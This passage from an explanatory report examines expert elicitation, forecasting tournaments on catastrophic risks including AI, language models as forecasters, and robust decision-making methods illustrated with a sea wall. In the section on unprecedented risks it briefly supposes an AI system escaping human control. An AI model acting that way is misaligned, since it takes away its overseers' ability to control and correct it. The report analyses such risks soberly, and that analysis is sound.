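They then estimated that preventing further invasions would avoid about $1.45 billion in losses over 50 years, slightly more than the $1.41 billion that the seaway would save in transport costs. Closing the seaway to ocean-going ships would therefore take 49 years to pay off. Less drastic measures, such as making ships exchange their ballast water in the deep ocean, would pay off sooner.

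The figure of 49 years is far too precise. The two totals differ by less than 3%, while the experts thought there was a 5% chance that the loss to sport fishing alone exceeded $800 million a year. The researchers also got their total of $138.3 million a year by adding the three medians, which usually gives too low a total when losses could be far above the median but not far below it. The estimates are more useful for showing that the damage may be as large as the benefit. Without them, an official might have counted the damage as zero because nobody had measured it.

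The experts also predicted fish catches, days spent fishing and water costs for 2025, which researchers could check against official figures as agencies publish them. But the policy argument depends on comparing the lakes with how they would have been without the invaders, which nobody can observe.

### Which foods make people ill

A health ministry may know roughly how many people catch *Salmonella* without knowing how many catch it from food. Suppose 10,000 people fall ill in a year. A programme that made all eggs safe could prevent 5,000 cases if eggs caused half of them, but only 1,000 if eggs caused a tenth and the rest came from other foods, dirty water or contact with animals.

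WHO needed such shares for many diseases and every region of the world, but many places had no data, so it asked experts. According to Resources, 74 experts served on 134 panels, with an average of ten on each. Each panel estimated how much of a disease reached people by different routes in a particular region.

These figures mean that the average expert served on about 18 panels, so some must have judged several diseases or regions. This fits badly with Sutherland and Burgman's advice to keep experts to their specialities. An expert who tended to attribute too much disease to food could also affect many of the results. WHO may have had little choice, since a separate group for every disease and region would have needed over a thousand experts.

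The experts answered calibration questions, but the shares they estimated are very hard to check. Doctors rarely find out which meal made a patient ill, and in countries with poor records they may not identify the disease either. A government can start from these estimates when deciding whether to spend money on food inspection or clean water, but that doesn't show that any government spent its money better.

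### The volcano on Montserrat

Officials on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had to make decisions much faster. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995 and drove people out of the south of the island, including the capital. Officials then had to keep deciding which areas were safe to enter. People might die if an area opened too early, but residents lost homes and income for as long as it stayed closed.

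Aspinall and other scientists used expert elicitation to assess the danger over 14 years. Bamber and colleagues say there were more than 70 rounds, or about one every ten weeks. Some experts changed, but the method and main questions stayed the same, so officials could see whether the estimated danger was rising or falling.

A series like this should be an unusually good test of expert judgement, because if experts estimate the probability of an explosion every few months, researchers can soon compare those estimates with how often explosions happen. Bamber and colleagues report "good consistency of performance", but experts can be consistent and still always overestimate the danger. In 2016 Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke said that the Montserrat data were not in their public collection of elicitation studies.

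Estimates of deaths are harder to check, because officials may evacuate a valley that experts call dangerous. It would be better to score forecasts of what the volcano does, such as whether hot ash and rock reach the valley, because an evacuation can't change that.

The long series is still good evidence that the authorities found the method useful. Committees often commission one report and ignore it, but they are less likely to keep asking for new estimates for 14 years if they have no use for them.

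### Did anyone decide better?

In all four cases, the evidence of accuracy comes mostly from calibration questions. The published accounts contain little evidence of accuracy on the quantities that governments asked about.

Before European authorities adopted the Classical Model to study the consequences of nuclear accidents, officials in Brussels had two teams follow the same procedure with different experts. Bamber and colleagues report that the teams' results agreed closely. This shows that the answers didn't depend much on who ran the exercise, though it doesn't prove that the answers were right. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended the method for estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

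These well-known examples can't show that elicitation improves decisions, though it may well do so. Neither the ice sheet papers nor the accounts of the other three cases compare what officials decided with what they would have decided without the experts' estimates.

One outcome wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a town builds a two-metre sea wall because experts give a 5% chance that a lower one would fail, and the sea then rises by only 60 cm. The extra height proves unnecessary, but may still have been a sensible precaution if a flood would have destroyed the town.

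A fairer test would give many officials the same realistic decision but show the elicited estimates to only half of them. Researchers could use past cases whose outcomes the officials don't know, and compare the consequences of each group's choices. A government could also ask its officials to write down their decision before and after seeing the experts' estimates. This would show whether the elicitation had changed the decision, though not which decision was better.

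## Expert forecasts of risks without precedent

Governments worry about some events with little or no precedent, such as a war between nuclear powers, an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Experts have no record of such events to extrapolate from and have never had feedback on their judgement about them. By contrast, glaciologists have watched ice sheets melt, and the scientists on Montserrat saw the volcano erupt repeatedly.

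### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran the largest tournament on such risks from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists who had proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on political events.

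The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Nobody in 2022 could check forecasts about 2100, so the organisers rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting other participants' answers. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for knowing the opinions of other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

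The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years.

| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
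| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

There was no comparable estimate for climate change. On that subject the tournament asked about things like temperatures and the cost of clean technology.

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of a hundred for extinction from an engineered pathogen. After four months of argument, with money at stake, neither group had moved the other's estimates much.

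Experts in a Delphi exercise usually move closer to agreement, but the tournament's participants did not. They seem to have understood one another and still disagreed about how the world works.

Each group may also have been biased. People rarely make a career of studying human extinction unless they already think it fairly likely. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where expecting little change is usually right, and this habit may mislead them when they forecast something that has never existed before.

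### What the first results showed

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
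| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists look better here, but the four results are far from independent. All of them depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who missed that would have been wrong on all four.

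Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

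Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual was no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. It may also have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend.

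People's accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any of the long-range catastrophes were. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the results so far give little guidance on whose long-range estimates to believe.

Waiting may not help much. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving the AI risk to 2100, and the specialists gave it 97%. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of unlikely events were hard to interpret for the same reason, and the probabilities here are even smaller.

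The errors about AI matter for the long-range estimates. Someone who gave a low estimate of the risk because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise that estimate. How far to raise it depends on how much more dangerous they think fast progress is, which the tournament's scores don't measure.

### The expert panel on AI

The institute has since asked about this directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the industry. The survey also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and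 physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), show roughly how far a mistake about progress could change an estimate of risk. Suppose an adviser considers only these two futures and gives the rapid one a 20% chance. The risk by 2100 is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the adviser triples the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk nearly doubles, to 6.8%.

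A world with rapid AI progress may also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries, and the experts' answers reflect these differences. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%.

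*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an earlier round in which the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that does better than about 90% of professionals in almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, the two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%.

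The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Since 2025, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts had, so the two groups now largely agree, although the superforecasters were more sceptical in 2022.

The latest round, from August 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A minister who sees only the round on catastrophes would miss the panel's views on benefits.

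The panel's short-range forecasts are already going out of date. In spring 2026, its members predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI scored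 94% by September.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where respondents expected 62% and AI reached 82%. People seem to forecast AI tolerably well a year ahead but underestimate its progress over longer periods.

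Experts who forecast AI's abilities well may not forecast its dangers well, because the dangers also depend on what governments, companies and criminals do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in a well-known scenario for 2026 mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

### Breaking a harm into steps

An organiser can ask experts about each event that would have to happen before a disaster, instead of asking for the chance of the disaster itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this for AI, using methods from the nuclear industry and other fields that plan for rare accidents. Its main application so far is to cyberattacks.

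The analysts first choose a scenario, made up of a type of attacker, a target and a method. They break it down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage if every stage succeeds. Experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate these numbers for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that achieved a given score on a test of relevant skills.

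Suppose the scenario is an attack on the computers of a water company, and the experts give these estimates:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of then reaching the pumps | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then doing damage before anyone notices | 40% | 40% |
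| Damage per successful attack | £2 million | £2 million |
| **Expected damage each year** | **£12 million** | **£27 million** |

Without AI, 100 attempts a year lead to 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 successful attacks, which cost £12 million. AI raises only two of the six numbers, each by half, but the damage more than doubles.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the six numbers in the first column is 50% too high, the total is about 11 times too high (1.5⁶), and the true damage is roughly £1 million. If the experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 but are equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, many of these cancel out and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Shared errors do the most harm, as they do when averaging several vets' judgements. An expert who thinks hackers are cleverer than they are will probably overestimate every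 stage.

The analysts therefore ask the experts for a range as well as a best estimate for each number. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total. This final range reflects only the uncertainty that the experts stated, so it will be too narrow if their ranges are too narrow. It also doesn't account for any attack that the analysts didn't think of.

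The clearest benefit is that people can see where they disagree. Two experts who put the annual damage at £1 million and £50 million may find that they differ only about how many groups can get into the network, which somebody could investigate. The tournament's participants had no shared list of the steps that would lead to the end of the world. The method's developers don't claim that it works for more diffuse harms, such as AI's effects on jobs, and there are still few recorded harms to check it against.

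### Language models as forecasters

Few people understand both AI and, say, water companies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore also explores using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. A model is available immediately and can estimate a thousand variations of the same scenario. Several groups have tested how good models' estimates are, at least for ordinary forecasts.

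The models have improved quickly. Lu (2025) tested them on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The best of them had better Brier scores than the website's general users but did clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better).

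The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Critics say this result is less impressive than it sounds. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the old human data as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

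Some of the test's questions also come from betting markets and forecasting websites, and the AI systems are told the current market estimate. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that estimate. A system could therefore score well on these questions by copying other people's forecasts.

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison because its professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 systems did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points, probably because the weak systems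 lowered the average.

Tests on past events are less reliable because the model may have already seen the answer. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman accuracy.

An official who wants to know whether a government will fall by Christmas can now reasonably ask a good AI system as well as, or instead of, a panel. But ministers more often want to know what will happen if they do something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that when the institute tested AI models on "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are using a computer game about building civilisations to find out whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision, because they can replay the same game with one choice changed.

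Alexander also reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have repeatedly underestimated AI. More importantly, every test of these systems uses questions with known answers, so they have no better record than anyone else on the risk of extinction.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an accepted theory. They wrote that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement, and that a government should have better reasons than a guess for restricting people's freedom.

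They are right that nobody can check these figures. The tournament's own results suggest that a forecaster's good record elsewhere is only weak support for them. The same caution applies to crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions. It reports that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

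The figures can also depend heavily on wording. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The experts' median was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

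The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication, so the answer for 2027 will be "no" even if AI solves a problem before then. The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. His 2027 forecast will get an almost perfect score, but a minister who took it as the chance of AI solving such a problem by then would be badly misinformed.

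Something similar happened with a question about whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the company had already released them. Even the organisers can make mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misreported a question that asked people to predict the panel's later opinion, and was corrected after a critic pointed out the error.

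The case for using numbers anyway is that a government can't avoid judging these risks. If it spends nothing on preventing engineered epidemics, it has decided that the danger is small or that the money would do little good, even if no one wrote this down. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that it is much harder to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime than a prediction that losses will rise tenfold. Regulators also need numbers to set and enforce limits such as the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

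This argument is strong for cybercrime, where forecasts can be checked against later losses, and for the testable steps of a risk model. It is weaker for extinction by 2100. An unstated guess can be worse than a stated one because nobody can challenge it, but a stated one can also do harm if it goes into a cost-benefit calculation and readers forget where it came from.

A minister can still use the tournament's forecasts for some decisions. Suppose a safety rule for AI is worth adopting only if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 1%. The specialists put the chance at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.1%, so the minister can adopt the rule without deciding which group to believe, unless both estimates are far too high. If the rule is worth adopting only above 5%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. The minister would then have to choose a group with almost no evidence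 about which is more accurate, or look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever is right.

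## Choosing a policy when experts cannot give reliable probabilities

A minister who can't tell which forecasters to believe is in much the same position as a coastal town planning a sea wall. Specialists disagree about how far the sea will rise, nobody can show who is right, and the engineers need a design now. The town could pick one forecast and build the wall that suits it, or it could compare the possible walls by how badly each would turn out if the forecast were wrong.

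### Known risks and deep uncertainty

People who face a known risk don't know what will happen, but they can agree on the odds, as insurers can with house fires.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, and how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives essentially this definition. For example, two glaciologists may have different theories of how ice sheets break up, or they may share a theory but give very different probabilities. Two residents may agree about the ice but not about whether to sacrifice the beach to protect the seafront hotels.

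Some researchers use "deep uncertainty" more narrowly. *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (Lam and Majszak, 2022) distinguishes it from high uncertainty, in which experts know little but still broadly agree on how the system works and what could happen. An expert can express high uncertainty with a wide 90% interval, but under deep uncertainty the interval depends on which expert the town asks.

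Asking more experts may not help. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* reports that many climate experts refuse to take part in Delphi surveys, and that those who do take part disagree too much to produce a single set of probabilities.

### Lempert's case against predicting first

Robert Lempert, a policy analyst at RAND, calls the usual way of using experts "predict then act". Experts forecast the future, and analysts then work out the best policy for that forecast.

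Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when uncertainty is deep, this approach can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. According to slides by Lempert, this is partly because rival analyses can lead to gridlock and an overly definite picture of the future can blind officials to surprises.

If the case for a sea wall depends on a forecast, opponents can stall the project by casting doubt on the forecast, which is much easier than showing that the wall is a bad idea. And if experts say the sea will rise 40 cm and it rises 70 cm, residents may stop listening to them.

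Lempert's approach grew partly out of arguments at RAND about computer models of war. In April 1982, as a British fleet began its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the course of the coming war with Argentina. The modellers declined, saying their models were for "insight", not prediction. The sceptics wondered what use insight was from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Lempert and his colleagues later answered that such a model can still show which plans would fail under which assumptions.

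Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, wants experts to stop asking what will happen and instead help find policies that turn out well "no matter what the future brings". No policy can do this in every possible future, since any sea wall would be too low for some imaginable sea level. A more modest aim is to find a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures.

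Even when experts cannot give reliable probabilities, they can still describe possible futures, explain the mechanisms that would lead to them, and say which warning signs to watch for. In the town, a glaciologist might explain how Antarctica could lose ice quickly, an engineer how waves would damage each wall, and an oceanographer which measurements would first show that the sea was rising faster than expected. This work may suit many experts better than forecasting, as Tetlock thinks it suits political experts.

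Governments should still use forecasts where they work. A town deciding whether to close its seafront tonight, for example, should use the weather forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, aims his criticism at "wicked problems" such as climate change, where people may not agree on what the problem is. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* also accepts that calculating risks from probabilities is often useful.

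### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures, without first assigning probabilities to them. It usually involves thousands of computer simulations, but an example with three futures is enough to show how it works.

Officials, residents and experts describe the decision by listing what they want, what they could do, what they don't know, and how these are connected. In this example, the town wants to keep down the total cost of building and flood damage. It could build a low wall or a high one, and it doesn't know whether the sea level will be low, middle or high.

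**A government should test each plan in every future.** The low wall would cost £10 million in total if the sea level is low, £30 million if it is medium and £100 million if it is high. The high wall would cost £40 million in total if the sea level is low or medium and £45 million if it is high.

**Analysts look for the conditions in which each plan fails.** The low wall does badly only if the sea rises enough to flood the town, while the high wall keeps the water out but wastes money if the sea stays low. When there are thousands of futures, a computer program searches for what the failures have in common. It might find that the low wall nearly always fails when the sea rises by more than 80 cm and storms become more frequent. RAND says that scenarios found this way come from testing the plan, whereas a few scenarios chosen in the traditional way can look arbitrary or biased.

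One way to compare the plans is to calculate each plan's regret, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. If the sea level is high, the low wall costs 100 and the high wall costs 45, so the low wall's regret is 55. If the sea level is low, the high wall costs 40 and the best plan costs 10, so the high wall's regret is 30.

**It helps to look for a better plan and test it too.** The low wall has only one weakness, so the engineers suggest building it on foundations strong enough for a taller wall and raising it later if necessary. This would cost £15 million, £32 million or £55 million.

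The table shows all three walls, in millions of pounds. The cheapest costs in the three futures are 10, 30 and 45.

| | Cost if sea level is low, middle, high | Regret if sea level is low, middle, high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10, 30, 100 | 0, 0, 55 | 55 |
| High wall | 40, 40, 45 | 30, 10, 0 | 30 |
| Low wall built to be raised | 15, 32, 55 | 5, 2, 10 | 10 |

A town that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should build the raisable wall. Choosing this way is called minimax regret, or "least worst regret". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that the rule appeals to infrastructure planners because it makes them look at the worst outcome instead of the average and gives weight to the futures in which their choice makes a real difference.

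In each of the three futures, some other wall is cheaper than the raisable one. An analyst who picked the most likely future and designed the cheapest wall for it would therefore never recommend the raisable wall.

Real studies use the same steps on a larger scale. In a study published in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert tested carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, separately and together, in 1,611 simulated futures. All the simulations matched the economic record since 1950, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies did best in most of these futures. Taxes alone did better when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily without help.

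### Two experts and three walls

The town may still want to know what its experts think is likely. Suppose Reed gives the low, middle and high sea levels probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, while Moss gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives the average cost each expert should expect, again in millions of pounds.

| | Reed | Moss |
|---|---|---|
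| Low wall | 0.6 × 10 + 0.38 × 30 + 0.02 × 100 = **19.4** | 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = **45.0** |
| High wall | 0.6 × 40 + 0.38 × 40 + 0.02 × 45 = **40.1** | 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 45 = **41.5** |
| Raisable wall | 0.6 × 15 + 0.38 × 32 + 0.02 × 55 = **22.3** | 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 32 + 0.3 × 55 = **33.8** |

Reed should prefer the low wall and Moss the raisable one. But the raisable wall is Reed's second choice, and by Reed's figures it costs only about £3 million more than the low wall, while by Moss's figures the low wall costs £11 million more than the raisable one. Reed might accept the raisable wall without changing any probabilities, which is what Lempert means by "agree on decisions".

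The council can also work out how likely a high sea level would have to be to justify the raisable wall. Compared with the low wall, the raisable wall costs £5 million more if the sea level is low and £2 million more if it is in the middle, but saves £45 million if it is high. However the experts divide the rest of the probability, the raisable wall is cheaper on average if the chance of a high sea level is above 10%, and the low wall is cheaper on average if the chance is below about 4%. (At 10%, the expected saving is 0.1 × 45 = £4.5 million, and the expected extra cost is at most 0.9 × 5 = £4.5 million.)

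So the council only needs to ask its experts whether the chance of a high sea level is above 10%, below 4% or in between. Some experts who would refuse to give an exact figure may be willing to answer that.

### Plans with triggers

The raisable wall is an example of an adaptive plan. The town takes a first step now, decides what to monitor, and agrees in advance what measurement will trigger the next step.

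The trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the wall is safe until the sea has risen 50 cm, and it takes ten years to design, pay for and build the extension. If the sea could rise as much as 1.5 cm a year, it might rise another 15 cm during the work, so the council should start when the rise reaches 35 cm. If experts think 2.5 cm a year is possible, the trigger should be 25 cm. The town still needs experts to judge how fast the sea could rise over a decade, but it no longer needs a forecast for 2100.

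Triggers can also stop a policy. In Robalino and Lempert's study, the subsidy for clean technology ended permanently if the technology's market share grew large enough, or if it was still too small after a set number of years.

Adaptive plans work only if somebody carries them out. Suppose the town builds the raisable wall, the sea rises, and a later council refuses to pay for the extension. The town has spent £5 million on stronger foundations and still suffers the flood, for a total cost of £105 million. Its regret is £60 million, which is worse than if it had built the ordinary low wall. A council that doubts its successors will pay could set aside the money now or build the high wall instead. Triggers are also little use against disasters that give no warning or arrive faster than anyone can build.

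### Ranges of probability

An expert who cannot give a single reliable probability can still give a lower and an upper probability, which together are called an imprecise probability.

Bets show the difference between giving an exact probability and giving a range. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the Greenland ice sheet passes the point where it is bound to melt. An expert who thinks the chance is exactly 40% should be willing to buy the ticket for less than £40 and sell it for more. An expert whose range is 20% to 60% would buy it for less than £20, sell it for more than £60, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Someone who knew nothing would give a range of 0% to 100% and never bet.

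*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) used this method because the evidence was too limited for precise answers. At a tipping point, a small change, such as a little more warming, sets off a much larger one. The study covered five: the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the near-collapse of an Atlantic current system, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

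Fifty-two scientists filled in a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006, and 43 of them gave probabilities. They considered three levels of warming up to 2200 and chose which tipping points to answer questions about. According to Lam and Majszak, the organisers tried to discourage overconfidence by asking them to imagine a colleague judging their work 20 years in the future.

The ranges were very wide, and a third of them covered at least half the scale from 0% to 100%. But they still contained some information. For warming of more than 4°C, most experts put the lower end of their range above about 10% for every one of the five tipping points.

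Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers of the most expert participants on each subject. They had no calibration questions and didn't want to assume that all the experts were equally good. So as well as averaging with equal weights, they let each expert's weight vary from zero to double the equal weight, and used the weights that gave the lowest result. If four experts gave lower bounds of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60% for a probability, the equal-weight average would be 25%. Doubling the weight of the two lowest answers and ignoring the others would reduce it to 5%.

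The table shows the lowest probability of triggering at least one of the five tipping points.

| Warming since 2000 | Equal weights | Most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper probabilities were close to 100% in every case but one, so governments could learn almost nothing from them. The lower probabilities could still affect a decision, since a lower bound of 16% is enough to justify any policy worth adopting at a probability of 10%.

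It is hard to keep people from turning a range back into a single number. The Potsdam Institute's *The odds of tipping* (2009), which announced the results, said that with 2 to 4°C of warming the scientists estimated "a one in six chance" that at least one part of the climate system would tip, but one in six was the bottom of the range. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the scientists were surer and less worried than they were.

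The lower bounds may also be too high. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may have attracted scientists who were already worried about tipping points, and no weighting can correct for people who stayed away. Asking about an event may also make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues point out that doubters could give a lower probability of zero, and 71% of the answers for the smallest warming did. Later researchers have instead tried to estimate the temperatures at which tipping points are crossed. Armstrong McKay et al. (2022), in *Reassessment of climate tipping points*, reviewed studies of past climates, observations and models. They concluded that the warming of about 1.1°C since pre-industrial times was already within the lower end of the uncertainty range for some tipping points.

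The town could also use ranges of probability. If it treats Reed's and Moss's probabilities as the ends of a range, it can rule out the high wall, because both experts, and anyone whose probabilities fell between theirs, would expect it to cost more than the raisable one. The choice between the low wall and the raisable one depends on how cautious the town is. The average cost could be as high as £45 million with the low wall, but no more than £34 million with the raisable one.

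*Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) applies similar reasoning to research spending. It uses several economic models and several sets of expert beliefs about technology costs to look for combinations of projects that still perform well when the models and the experts disagree.

### Where judgement comes back in

A method that doesn't use probabilities from experts still depends on their judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures. If the town had left out the high sea level, the low wall's largest regret would have been zero. Suppose instead that the town adds an extreme sea level, at which the low wall costs £300 million, the high wall £120 million and the raisable wall £200 million. The largest regrets are now 180, 30 and 80, so the town should build the high wall, even though nobody has said this future is at all likely.

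*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) proves that this is a general problem. When planners choose an amount of something, such as the height of a wall, and the costs follow the usual kind of curve, two extreme scenarios determine the result. The others make no difference unless they become more extreme. In the sea wall example, deleting the middle sea level would not change any wall's largest regret. In 2016 Great Britain was using this method to decide how much electricity generating capacity to secure several years ahead, so a lot of money depended on how plausible two scenarios were.

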